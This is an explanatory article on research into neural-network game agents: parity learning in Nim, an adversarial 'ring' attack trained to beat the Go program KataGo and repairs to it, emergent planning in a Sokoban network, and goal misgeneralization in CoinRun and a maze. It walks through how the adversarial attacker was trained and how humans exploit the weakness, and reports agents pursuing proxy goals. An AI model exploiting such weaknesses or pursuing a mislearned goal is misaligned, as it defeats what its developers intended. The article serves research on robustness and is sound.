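In most board games, seeing part of the board gives some indication of who is ahead, but in Nim it often gives none. For example, suppose no heap on the five-heap board holds more than seven counters, and the heap that started with seven is hidden. The hidden heap could hold anything from zero to seven counters, and exactly one of these eight sizes makes the position a loss. This is true whatever the four visible heaps contain, so seeing them doesn't help a player tell who is ahead.

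Neural networks have trouble with parity even when every label is correct. Zhou and Riis (2023), in *Exploring Parity Challenges in Reinforcement Learning through Curriculum Learning with Noisy Labels*, summarize a proof by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues. A string of n bits has 2ⁿ possible parity functions, one for each set of bits that could count. For random strings and any given network weights, the proof compares the gradients that these functions would produce:

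variance of the gradient across the functions ≤ C / 2ⁿ,

where C doesn't depend on which bits count. With 30 bits, the variance is about a billionth of C. The network therefore receives practically the same update whichever bits matter, and a simple network in the original experiments did no better than guessing at that length.

The limit applies to strings drawn uniformly from all possible strings, but self-play produces a different mix. As the players empty the board, the input fills with zeros, so the program also sees many easy positions. Such variety can help. Zhou and Riis describe an LSTM that failed to learn the parity of strings of exactly 50 bits but succeeded when the lengths varied between 1 and 50.

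But self-play also produces wrong labels. If a player in a losing position wins because the opponent makes a mistake, training labels that position a win. Early on, both sides play almost at random, so the labels are a poor guide to the true values. In their 2023 experiments, Zhou and Riis trained LSTMs on a mix of easy and hard strings and deliberately made some labels wrong. With strings of 100 bits, error rates above 5% impeded learning. In many tasks, similar inputs have similar answers, so a network can use nearby examples to compensate for a few wrong labels. Nearby examples don't help in this way with parity, because flipping any single bit reverses the answer.

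### Staircases and leaps

Parity becomes much easier to learn if the target also contains simpler terms that lead up to it. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, write each bit as +1 or −1, so that the parity of several bits is simply their product. They compare two functions of four bits hidden among d inputs:

- a staircase, z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄
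- a lone parity, z₁z₂z₃z₄

The staircase and the lone parity depend on the same four bits. With the staircase, the network can find z₁ first, because z₁ correlates with the answer on its own. Once the network responds to z₁, the term z₁z₂ makes the second bit easier to find, and so on. With the lone parity, the network has to find all four bits together.

The leap of a function measures this difference. Put its terms in the order that keeps each step as small as possible, and count how many new bits each term introduces. The largest of these counts is the leap. Training takes a number of steps of order d^(leap − 1), but at least of order d:

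| Function | Leap | Order of training steps | For d = 100, ignoring constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| four-bit staircase | 1 | d | 100 |
| four-bit parity | 4 | d³ | 1 million |
| eight-bit parity | 8 | d⁷ | 100 trillion |
| eight-bit parity plus the parity of its first four bits | 4 | d³ | 1 million |

A single intermediate term reduces the estimate for eight-bit parity by a factor of 100 million. Rewards for simpler logic functions played a similar role in Avida. The general formula is a conjecture, but Abbe and colleagues proved a version of it for two-layer networks with normally distributed inputs and a modified training procedure.

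They also trained a network on a function whose four terms used the first 1, 5, 9 and 14 bits. The network learned one term after another, and its error plateaued before each drop. As with the 64-bit strings in blocks, a flat error curve didn't mean that learning had finished.

Nim has no such staircase. If the heap sizes are random and written in binary, every term of the function that separates wins from losses includes at least one digit from each heap, so the leap equals the number of heaps. The formula doesn't give a training time for Nim, because it assumes that only a few of many inputs matter, and in Nim they all do.

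### A curriculum of mostly empty strings

The order of the examples can also provide intermediate steps. In *Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs*, Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi (2023) mix dense strings, in which each bit is a 1 with probability one half, with sparse strings, which are almost all zeros. The curriculum trains on the sparse strings first and then on the whole set.

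In their main experiment, the answer was the parity of 5 bits out of 100, and each bit of a sparse string was a 1 with probability 0.01. Such a string contains one 1 on average. If it contains exactly one, the answer is 1 when that bit is among the five relevant bits and 0 otherwise. Each relevant bit therefore has a correlation of about 0.43 with the answer, while the other 95 have none. In dense strings, all 100 correlations are zero. Once the network has identified the five bits, it can learn from the dense strings how to combine them.

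Abbe and colleagues prove that a two-layer network trained with this curriculum learns the parity of any fixed number of bits in about d steps, apart from logarithmic factors. If sparse strings make up less than about one in d⁴ of the data and the parity depends on at least six bits, a network of similar size that sees the same data in random order needs on the order of d² steps. The proof for random order assumes noisy gradients. The curriculum doesn't require knowing which bits matter, because it sorts strings only by their number of ones.

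In the experiments, the curriculum reduced the number of examples needed the most when 1% of the strings were sparse. When half were sparse, training in random order already included enough easy examples, and the curriculum slowed learning. The curriculum also helped mainly with the simplest part of a target. When the target was the sum of a five-bit parity and a separate six-bit parity, the network learned the five-bit part sooner, but the curriculum helped little with the six-bit part.

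Self-play in Nim includes sparse positions, near the end of each game, but it doesn't present them first or guarantee that their labels are correct.

### Is the network or the training at fault?

The LSTM was small, and 100 simulations per move is not many. Zhou and Riis acknowledge that they did not try every architecture and setting. They say they aimed to diagnose the difficulty, not to prove that such programs can never master Nim.

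Two of their controlled tests narrow down the cause. In the first, they replaced the networks with tables that had a separate entry for each position on the five-heap board, and kept everything else the same. The table's top-ranked move was correct about 80% of the time, roughly twice as often as the policy network's. Self-play and search could therefore produce useful training targets on this board, but the network didn't learn them well. A table only memorizes, though, so it wouldn't help on a board with too many positions to visit.

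The second test addresses the objection that the board encoding was to blame. Zhou and Riis kept the encoding but gave each player their own heaps. The best strategy is then to take one counter at a time to avoid running out of moves, and the policy network learned this within ten rounds of training. This rules out a basic fault in the program, but the strategy is so simple that the test doesn't show whether a different encoding would make the nim-sum easier to learn.

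Riis later trained a network without self-play or wrong labels. The network was an ordinary one with two hidden layers, and it learned from correct moves in a set of a million examples. Each position had 20 heaps of up to 15 counters, with the heap sizes written in binary. The network chose a winning move in only about 8% of test positions, while guessing among the 15 possible nonzero nim-sums would give about 7%.

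A second network also received the previous board, which always had a nim-sum of 0. The new nim-sum therefore depends only on the heap that changed. If the previous board was [3, 5, 6] and the opponent reduced the five to four, the new nim-sum is 5 and 4 added in binary without carrying, which is 1, so reducing the three to two restores 0. This network stayed near 54% for a while and then reached 99.998%. During the plateau, almost all its errors were in the last binary digit of the change it made to a heap.

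The current board already determines the winning move, so a perfect player wouldn't need the previous one. Adding the previous board lets the network compare two numbers instead of calculating a parity over 20 heaps. The one-board network therefore failed at the parity calculation even without the difficulties of reinforcement learning. However, this was a single training run with one small network. Riis also describes a recurrent network that reads the heaps one by one and keeps a running nim-sum, but hasn't tested whether training would produce it.

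Larger networks of a different type have similar trouble with Chomp, another impartial game. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (Kong, Ram and Yu, 2026) used convolutional networks, the standard choice for board games. Each move in Chomp removes a square from a grid, along with everything below and to the right of it, and whoever takes the poisoned corner loses. The first player can always win, but for most rectangles nobody knows a simple rule for doing so.

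| Chomp board and training | Winning moves found in self-play games | Games without a mistake | Winning moves found in random positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 10, self-play only | 61% | 0 of 60 | 17 of 34 |
| 10 × 11, self-play only | 47% | 0 of 60 | 14 of 35 |
| 9 × 10, with correct moves from a solver | 95% | 34 of 60 | 34 of 34 |
| 10 × 11, with correct moves from a solver | 100% | 60 of 60 | 29 of 35 |

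Trained by self-play alone, the program got the first move wrong in all 120 games. In sample games on square boards, where the first player can win by making the position symmetrical and then copying the opponent, it found every winning move. Adding correct moves from a solver to the training improved play on both rectangular boards. On the larger one, the program made no mistakes in games from the normal start but missed some winning moves in random positions, so it played like a champion but not an expert. Showing the network recent boards as well as the current one had worked for Nim but didn't help in Chomp, because one move can change many rows at once and comparing two boards doesn't reduce the problem to a simple calculation.

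In *AI's game playing still has flaws, research shows*, a statement from his university, Queen Mary University of London, Riis concludes that impressive performance doesn't prove that a system has learned the underlying principle. The Nim experiments tested small networks that learned from scratch, either through self-play or from examples of correct moves. They don't show a limit on what AI can do in 2026, when a language model can explain the nim-sum and write a short program that plays Nim perfectly.

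## Go: a weakness in programs that beat the best humans

The programs that failed at Nim were small and had little training. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, plays far better than any human, and its current training run has used more than 95 million games. Yet it has misjudged a kind of position that amateurs handle easily. Wang, Gleave and colleagues exposed this weakness in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) by training a second program to beat KataGo.

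### Groups, liberties and rings

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Stones of one color that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. When the opponent fills the last liberty, the whole group is removed from the board. A group that encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, is safe, because the opponent may play in an eye only if that move captures the group, and it can't while the other eye is still empty.

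A cyclic group is a group of stones that forms a closed loop, such as a ring of black stones around some white ones. If the white stones inside have two eyes, the ring can't capture them. If other white stones also surround the ring from outside, Black has to make eyes for the ring or capture some white stones before the ring's liberties run out.

A short stretch of a ring of stones looks just like part of an ordinary line, because each stone has a neighbor of its own color on either side. A player has to follow the line all the way round to find out whether it closes and to count each liberty exactly once.

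### An opponent trained to exploit KataGo

KataGo learned by self-play, much as AlphaZero did. Wang and colleagues trained their attacker in a similar way, but its opponent was a fixed copy of KataGo:

1. The attacker starts with random weights and learns only from its own moves, so that it doesn't simply copy KataGo.
2. When its search looks ahead, it asks KataGo's network how KataGo would reply. It can't see the network's weights.
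3. It first faces an early version of KataGo without search. Whenever it wins often enough, it moves on to a later version, and finally to versions that search more.

The first attacker won by tricking KataGo's network into passing too early, which ended the game. Wang and colleagues added a rule that forbids KataGo to pass while passing could still change the result, and this attacker then lost all 1,000 games. They then trained a new attacker against the patched program. It learned to lure KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, called a cyclic group, and then capture it.

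The ring attacker also beats KataGo without the patch:

| Positions KataGo searches per move | Attacker's wins | Games |
|---|---|---|
| none | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans when it searches 4,096 positions per move, and searching 10 million takes more than an hour per move on a good home computer. The attacker searched only 600 positions per move, and its training used about 14% as much computing power as KataGo's. The attacker is a poor Go player that loses to amateurs, but it beats KataGo from the normal starting position, so KataGo isn't even a champion in the sense used for Nim.

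Kellin Pelrine, a co-author and strong amateur, learned the method from the attacker's games. Without computer help, Pelrine won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. By contrast, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, received a two-stone head start in an ordinary match against KataGo in July 2026. Shin lost the first game, as the newspaper 羊城晚报 reported in *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026), but won the other two.

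*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* describes how a human can beat KataGo. The player builds a small living group inside KataGo's territory, lets KataGo surround it with a ring of stones, and loosely surrounds that ring. The player then fills the ring's liberties while KataGo plays non-urgent moves elsewhere. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99% until a move or two before the player captures the ring.

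### Counting liberties from neighbor to neighbor

David Wu, who created KataGo, proposed an explanation in a comment on the same article. KataGo's network was convolutional, so in most of its layers each point on the board receives information only from the points around it. Information from distant points has to pass from neighbor to neighbor through dozens of layers. A natural way to count liberties in such a network is for each stone to add its own liberties to the total it receives from one side and pass the sum to the other.

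Take a row of four stones with four liberties, each of which touches only one stone:

| Stone | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own liberties | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total heard from the left | 0 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Total heard from the right | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Sum | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The method gives every stone the right number. It also works for groups with branches, as long as the branches don't join up again. In a ring, however, the messages never reach an end. Suppose a ring of 20 stones has four liberties. A message travelling clockwise has counted all four after 20 steps, but it keeps going round, and its count rises to eight after 40 steps and twelve after 60. A ring close to capture therefore looks safe.

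To count correctly, the network would have to track which stones a message had already passed, which would use more of its capacity. Wu estimates that large rings whose safety is in doubt occur in fewer than one game in 1,000. The simpler method is therefore right in more than 99.9% of games, and self-play offers very little reward for replacing it. The parity learner's heuristic similarly scored 99% because inputs with two ones were rare.

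### What supports this explanation

Wu's most direct evidence comes from editing positions. When he broke the ring at one point without letting the stones inside escape, KataGo's misjudgment went away. This shows that the closed loop causes the misjudgment, but it doesn't prove that the network counts liberties twice. Wu is more than 70% confident that the combination of a convolutional network and rare examples is the main reason.

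The network may also be using some other rule that fails on rings. In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, a March 2026 interview, Wu describes a rule of thumb for recognizing false eyes, which are eyes the opponent can eventually destroy. An eye is usually false if the opponent holds at least two of the four points diagonal to it. But in a ring, two eyes that look false by this rule can keep the group alive. An expert player who commented on *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* expects such networks to estimate how many moves a capture would realistically take, rather than count literal liberties.

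Wang and colleagues compared the network's internal activity on two positions that differed by a single stone, which completed the ring in one of them. The activity was similar in layer 25 but clearly different in a few channels of layer 26. Training on ring positions changed the same channels. These results show where the network responds to rings, but not what it calculates there.

Other programs have the same weakness. Without further training, the attacker won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, even though its search simulated KataGo's replies instead of theirs. Both programs are superhuman, so an attacker that loses to amateurs should never beat them by ordinary play. Wu also found that both, and a third program called MiniGo, badly misjudge rings. All of them combine convolutional networks with self-play, so the shared weakness could come from either.

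More search reduces the weakness but doesn't remove it. Increasing KataGo's search about 2,400-fold, from 4,096 to 10 million positions, cut the attacker's wins from 97% to 72%. Search uses the network to judge the positions it reaches, so it can reveal the network's error only if it looks far enough ahead to reach the capture.

### Three attempts at repair

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with a ring attack under way, and they later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. KataGo's judgment of many such positions improved dramatically within two months, so its earlier training had not left it unable to learn about them. The original attacker soon stopped winning. But after Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further against a KataGo network from May 2023, it won 47% of its games by using a slightly different ring.

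Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later versions and two other repairs in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). One repair was nine rounds of attack and defense. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself, and then the attacker trained against the improved KataGo.

The other repair replaced the convolutional network with a transformer, in which every point can exchange information with every other point in a single layer. The new program learned entirely from its own games and reached the level of top human players when it searched 32,768 positions per move. It still misjudged rings, even on boards as small as 11 by 11, which suggests that neighbor-to-neighbor counting is not the whole cause.

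| Program | Attacker | Positions searched per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| no repair | original | 4,096 | 97% |
| added positions, May 2023 | retrained, ring | 4,096 | 47% |
| added positions, December 2023 | retrained, ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| added positions, December 2023 | new, no ring | 512 | 91% |
| added positions, May 2024 | retrained, ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| nine rounds | last of the series, ring | 65,536 | 42% |
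| nine rounds | separately trained, ring | 512 | 81% |
| nine rounds | separately trained, ring | 4,096 | 4% |
| transformer | original | 512 | 2.5% |
| transformer | retrained, ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The repairs made attacks harder. *Beyond the Board* (2024), by the same team, reports that against the December 2023 network, the ring attacker's wins fell from 65% to 27% when KataGo searched 65,536 positions. The separately trained attacker in the table used less than 5% as much computing power as the program it faced, but its win rate fell to nearly zero when that program searched more.

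The attacker without a ring exploits a different heuristic. It gets KataGo to give away two stones in a shape that is usually harmless. KataGo then needs to take one stone back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids it. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, Wu reports that the network's predictions in these positions didn't change when he changed the repetition rule. The network had the rule as an input but apparently hadn't learned that it matters here, because the rule almost never affects the result.

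The transformer result weakens the part of Wu's explanation that blames convolution, but not the part about rare examples. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program whose only opponent is a copy of itself may never explore certain strategies. If it rates rings as safe, it will rarely attack one, so its training games will include few captured rings. The agent in the grid world had a similar problem, because it never got past the pit to find the goal. Tseng and colleagues did not test a program trained without self-play, so this remains a conjecture.

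### Where things stand in 2026

Mixing convolutional and transformer layers may help. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) alternated the two in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*. In 720 games that started with a ring on the board, the original attacker beat a purely convolutional network 70% of the time and the mixed network 24% of the time. Both networks had learned from human games. In the other experiments, training a new attacker broke the defense, but Ju and colleagues did not try this against the mixed network.

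In the Go Magic interview, Wu says that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong. He still considers the underlying problem unsolved, because some combination of a large enough ring and other complications will still fool the network. In August 2026, 凤凰网科技 reported in *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* that the former world champion Ke Jie had told livestream viewers that people can beat the top programs by pretending to play stupidly, even after giving the programs nine handicap stones. His remark agrees with Pelrine's results, but it isn't a test of any particular program.

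KataGo has also released its own transformer networks. AI Sensei's *Transformers are here* reports that they are stronger and make fewer mistakes in complicated fights. But being stronger doesn't guarantee that they can handle rings, because the unrepaired KataGo was already superhuman when it lost to rings.

### Adding one kind of failure at a time

Training against known attacks is a curriculum built from the learner's latest mistakes. Over the nine rounds, KataGo, using a moderate amount of search, won more than 95% of its games against the attacker it had just trained on. It also continued to beat the earlier attackers, because their games were still in its training data. This counts against a worry raised in the comments on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, that a network might learn to avoid rings in one corner of the board, forget this when the attacks move to another corner,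 and keep repeating this cycle.

KataGo could still defend against the earlier attacks but didn't generalize from them. The attackers varied the size and position of the ring and the stones inside it. To a human, these are minor variations that call for much the same defense, but the network seemed to learn each one separately. Wu points out that the ring can be large or small and can have a big eye, a small eye or none. The group inside can be alive, dead or undecided, and the ring may also be racing against stones outside it. Six such features with three options each would give 729 combinations. Each attacker finds one or two that work and isn't rewarded for finding others, so nine rounds cover very few.

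The added positions also leave the task underspecified, because a network can judge them all correctly either by learning the general rule for rings or by learning a separate correction for each type it has seen. Both solutions earn the same training reward until a new type appears. The curriculum for parity worked better because the network could learn from the sparse strings which bits mattered in every string, including the dense ones.

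An attacker can get stuck in training too, which makes a defense look better than it is. After rounds five, six and eight, the newly trained attackers won few games against KataGo when it searched deeply. But the last attacker, which trained for longer, beat those versions of KataGo. So a low win rate may only mean that the attacker hasn't trained for long enough.

Finding new attacks also took 18 times as much computing power as KataGo needed to learn to resist them. Tseng and colleagues therefore suggest looking for ways to generate many different attacks with less computing power, and for methods that help a network generalize from a few. Training against a varied population of opponents is another option, and might uncover strategies like the ring attack before anyone sets out to find them.

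## Sokoban: a network that learned to plan from reward alone

KataGo could keep misjudging rings because they almost never decided its training games. In the puzzle game Sokoban, short-sighted play reduces reward in the training levels, and a network trained by reward alone learned something much closer to a general method.

### A game in which one push can be final

In Sokoban, the player walks around a warehouse and pushes boxes onto marked targets. The player can't pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there, and a single wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The training levels have four boxes, four targets and a playable area of eight by eight squares.

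In one common version, the agent earns 1 for pushing a box onto a target and 10 for finishing the level. It loses 1 for pushing a box off a target and 0.1 for every step. Suppose an agent rushes three boxes onto the nearest targets, which blocks the fourth. Over an episode of 120 steps, it earns 3 − 12 = −9. An agent that solves the level in 30 steps earns 4 + 10 − 3 = 11. The greedy agent gets its first rewards sooner but finishes 20 points behind, so the training reward favors the better policy.

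### A network without a model of the game

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained a network called DRC (deep repeated ConvLSTM). Its memory has three layers, each a grid laid out like the board with 32 numbers per square. To update a square, the network combines its numbers with those of neighboring squares, using the same weights everywhere on the board. The network runs through all three layers three times before each move and keeps its memory from one move to the next.

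The training was model-free, which means that the network learned which actions to take without having to predict the next board. It had no simulator of the game, and nobody programmed a search into it. After a billion steps of training, it solved more new levels than networks designed for planning:

| Network | New levels solved |
|---|---|
| DRC | 99% |
| ResNet, a deep convolutional network without memory | 96% |
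| I2A, which simulates future moves inside the network | 84% |
| LSTM, with a memory not laid out like the board | 74% |
| value iteration network, which mirrors a planning algorithm | 56% |

The network learned better when it trained on more levels. The full training set had 900,000. When Guez and colleagues used only 1,000, the network did worse even on those 1,000 levels, although it could have memorized them. They believe a large set contains enough easy levels to form a natural curriculum, whereas an agent trained on few levels may never solve the hard ones even once. They did not test this explanation separately.

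The shared weights probably helped too. A push works the same way on every square in Sokoban, so what the network learns about pushing in one place applies everywhere. In the two-state problem, a shared parameter created a trap because the two states needed opposite actions.

### Reading the plan

Guez and colleagues judged planning by behavior. For example, their agent solved about 5% more medium-difficulty levels when they made it stand still for a few steps at the start, which gave the network time to compute. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter standard, under which an agent plans if it forms sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and uses them to guide its actions.

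They looked for such sequences with linear probes, which are small classifiers that predict a piece of information from a network's activity. One probe takes the 32 numbers at a single square and predicts whether the agent will later push a box off that square, and in which direction. With only 160 weights, this probe is too small to solve the puzzle by itself. A second probe predicts from which side the agent will step onto the square.

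The probes did far better than similar probes that read the board directly. When drawn as arrows on the board, their predictions mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Several routes grew at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. When a route ran into an obstacle, the network often replaced it with another. The predictions also became more accurate while the agent stood still, as expected if the network was improving a plan.

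### Changing the plan

If the network uses these routes, changing them should change its behavior. Bush and colleagues made 400 levels with a short and a long route, counting rotated and mirrored copies. In half of them the two routes were paths for the agent, and in the other half they were paths for a box. At each square of the short route, they added the probe's weights for "never" to the network's memory. At the start of the long route, they added the weights for the direction that leads into it. The test counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the longer route. For changes to the last layer, the success rates were:

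| Route changed | Using the probe's weights | Using random weights |
|---|---|---|
| the agent's own path | 98.8% | 27.8% |
| a box's path | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) tried a harder version of this test in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*. They used thousands of positions from standard levels that an agent can't solve greedily, and checked whether changing the memory at one square changed the next move as intended. The F1 score below runs from 0 to 100 and is high only if most of a probe's predictions are right and it misses few cases.

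| Probe | F1 score | Changes that had the intended effect |
|---|---|---|
| direction of box pushes | 86.4 | 49.3% |
| direction of the agent's steps | 72.3 | 7.1% |

The second probe predicted the agent's steps fairly well, but changing what it read hardly affected those steps. The first figure understates the influence of the box plan, because the agent often would not push a box where it would obviously jam. When the researchers counted a success if any of the three other directions worked without an obvious jam, the rate rose to 82.5%.

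### Walking in circles to gain time

Standing still for six extra steps raised the network's success rate on medium-difficulty levels by 4.7%. The extra time helped the network act less greedily. Without it, the network pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early in the levels that it solved only with the extra time.

The network also learned on its own to gain time. It sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, although each step reduced its reward by 0.1. Most circles began within the first five moves, and forcing the agent to stand still for six steps removed about three-quarters of these early circles. During circles, the F1 score of the box probe rose by 0.96 points per step, compared with 0.60 at similar moments without a circle.

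Taufeeque and colleagues also trained new networks that could stand still for a smaller penalty than walking. The smaller the penalty, the more often the networks stood still instead of walking in circles, while the total time spent on both stayed about the same. Some circles may still be accidental, but most seem to be a learned way of delaying an irreversible push.

### How the network builds a route

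Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, traced the plan to individual parts of the network. The three layers have 96 channels in all, each of which holds one number per square. They found that 59 channels store planned moves. A high number in a "box right" channel, for instance, means that a box on that square will go right. The network builds a route as follows:

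1. Weights that detect boxes and targets mark the first few squares of possible routes.
2. Other weights extend each route one square at a time, forward from boxes and backward from targets. They favor straight lines over turns.
3. Walls produce negative numbers, which spread back along a blocked route and weaken it until another can take over.
4. Where two directions compete on one square, each suppresses the other, and the stronger one wins.
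5. A further set of channels picks out the agent's next step.

Erasing the stored memory of the 59 channels at each step cut the share of solved levels by 57.6%. Erasing the memory of the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%, compared with 41.3% for 37 channels picked at random from the 59. To test the third step, the researchers turned the negative numbers at obstacles into positive ones. In the channels for distant moves, this stopped the blocked route from fading in 85% of cases.

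Four more networks, trained from different starting weights, developed similar structures. In the main network, the competition between directions was in place after 19 million of two billion training steps. Training on reward alone therefore produced this competition early and, as far as five runs can show, reliably.

These weights contain a partial model of the game, which covers where a push takes a box and the fact that walls block it. The network builds routes with this model but chooses between them with a heuristic. It favors the route that connects first, which is usually the shorter one because routes grow one square at a time, but it doesn't compare lengths. When the researchers started the network with two partly built routes of 13 and 7 squares, each two squares short of completion, it chose the longer one.

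In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues tentatively concluded that the network doesn't search, because they found no values attached to competing plans. The later work found that the network holds competing routes in memory at the same time, with strengths that act much like values. This is close to the search that the 2024 team had looked for.

### Larger and harder levels

The network performed well with more boxes than it was trained on. Guez and colleagues trained it on levels with four boxes, and with seven it solved only 3.5% fewer levels. A smaller version solved 18.5% fewer.

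The network that Taufeeque and colleagues trained solved 99.3% of ordinary test levels but only 76.6% of medium ones, which a smaller network had failed to solve in ten attempts. Training on medium levels helped Guez and colleagues' network reach 91.5% on them, and a version with nine separate layers instead of three repeated ones reached 94%. The nine-layer version also solved 80% of an even harder set.

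The network's final part accepts only boards of the original size, so for larger boards Taufeeque and colleagues replaced it with a small probe that reads the next move from any square, and combined the probe's outputs. The modified network matched the original's moves only 77.9% of the time on medium levels, but it solved 64 of 484 levels that were larger than the training levels in both dimensions.

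They also built simple levels in which a box has to follow a long zigzag. The network solved these up to 15 by 15 but failed from 16 by 16 upward, however much time it had. The later study found that it failed because the numbers that mark a route fade as the route gets longer. Multiplying the weights that update the memory by 1.2 let the network solve zigzags up to 25 by 25. So the network already had a method that worked on larger boards, but the signal marking the route was too weak. A stronger signal would have earned little or no extra reward on the small training boards.

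### What an agent's choices reveal about its world

Richens and colleagues proved that one can also recover a model without looking inside the network, from the choices of any agent that handles long chains of subgoals well. The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states and fixed rules, that the agent sees the whole state, and that every state is reachable from every other.

The proof offers the agent a series of bets. Suppose a robot's push moves a crate with probability 0.3, which the tester doesn't know. The robot has to try the push ten times, returning to the same state before each try. If its first action is A, it reaches its goal when at most k pushes work. If its first action is B, it reaches its goal when more than k work. The best possible agent picks the more likely outcome:

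| k | At most k pushes work | More than k work | First action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 85% | B |
| 2 | 38% | 62% | B |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | A |
| 4 | 85% | 15% | A |

The tester sees only the first action, but can conclude from the switch at k = 3 that the probability is roughly between 0.26 and 0.36. If the agent only has to be half as likely to succeed as the best possible agent, it may switch at 2, 3 or 4, so the estimate is less precise. More tries make the estimate more precise again, but they require longer chains of subgoals.

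An agent whose goals must all be met on the next step never faces such a bet, so its choices don't reveal how likely each action is to work. If only one action can move the crate, that action is the right choice whether it works 30% or 90% of the time.

Richens and colleagues tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. As the agents learned to handle longer chains, the average error of the recovered model fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the chain length. The error fell even though every agent failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions, so the method may work in more cases than the proof covers.

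### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem doesn't cover the Sokoban network, which pursues only one kind of goal in a game where some states can't be reached from others. For example, a box in a corner can never leave it. The network's partial model is therefore an experimental finding.

The theorem assumes a competent agent, so it also guarantees nothing about the program that failed at seven-heap Nim. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) proves that if an agent falls short on some of the goals, one can construct a false model of the environment in which the same choices would meet the required standard. The agent's choices therefore aren't enough to determine which model is right. Similarly, KataGo's strength in ordinary positions didn't guarantee that it would play well when stones formed a ring.

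What the agent can observe matters too. Cifuentes points out that if all states look the same to an agent, its best policy may not depend on the transition probabilities, in which case nobody can recover them from its choices.

Even if someone can extract a model from an agent's policy, the agent might not use that model. A huge table listing the right action for every goal and history would satisfy the theorem without any planning.

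### Telling a model from a collection of heuristics

Probes can also suggest a model where there is none. Imagine an agent that pushes every box to the right until it hits a wall. It has no plan, but its future pushes follow from the board, so a powerful enough probe could predict them all. Richens and colleagues warn that a trained probe can leave it unclear whether the model is in the agent, in the probe or in both. Each of the common tests has a similar weakness:

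| Test | How a collection of heuristics could pass | Stricter check |
|---|---|---|
| high scores on new levels | the cases in which it fails are rare | build levels in which the obvious heuristic fails |
| a probe predicts future moves | the moves follow from a habit, or the probe does the work | compare with a probe that reads only the board |
| changing the stored plan changes the behavior | a fixed habit could have produced the plan | trace how the weights build the plan |
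| extra time improves play | repeating a simple rule can also refine an answer | measure whether the plan itself improves |
| the agent's choices reveal the rules of its world | it stores the right choices without using a model | look inside for predictions that guide its actions |

Researchers have applied the stricter check in each of the first four rows to the Sokoban network, with mixed results. Its rule for extending routes works on boards it never saw in training, but its method for choosing between routes can fail on simple boards. In one level, it keeps trying to push two boxes onto the same target. Moving an obstacle that shouldn't matter sometimes changes its route. Taufeeque and colleagues can't yet explain how it decides when to switch from one box to another.

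## A mouse that learns to go to the corner instead of the cheese

In Sokoban, a greedy agent loses reward in many training levels, so training favors planning. In other training sets, a heuristic loses almost no reward. This can cause goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in new surroundings but pursues the wrong goal.

### A coin at the end of every level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first demonstrations of this failure in deep reinforcement learning. The best known uses CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. Its only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin. A program generates the levels, so the agent can't just memorize a sequence of moves. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the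 level, next to a wall.

The researchers then put the coin in random places. The trained agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, and it generally ignored the coin. The reward was correct, since it depended only on the coin. But in every training level, running to the right had earned the same reward as getting the coin.

An agent running to the right sometimes hits the coin by accident, so the baseline is how often an agent would touch an invisible coin. Agents that had always trained with the coin at the end of the level missed it less often than this baseline predicts, so the coin had some influence on them. Placing the coin in a random spot in just 2% of training levels made agents much more likely to go for it, and raising that percentage helped further.

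The agent's critic and policy had learned different goals. The critic, which predicts future reward, gave high values to the end of the level whether or not a coin was there. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the critic's values peaked just before the wall, but the policy kept moving right and went through it in all 114 trials.

Varying the cheese's position a little during training isn't always enough to stop an agent from relying on it. In a maze where the cheese had always been in the upper right corner, the agent learned to go to that corner. Agents trained with the cheese anywhere in a region around the corner still relied on the corner's location until the region was quite large.

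### Levels that distinguish two goals

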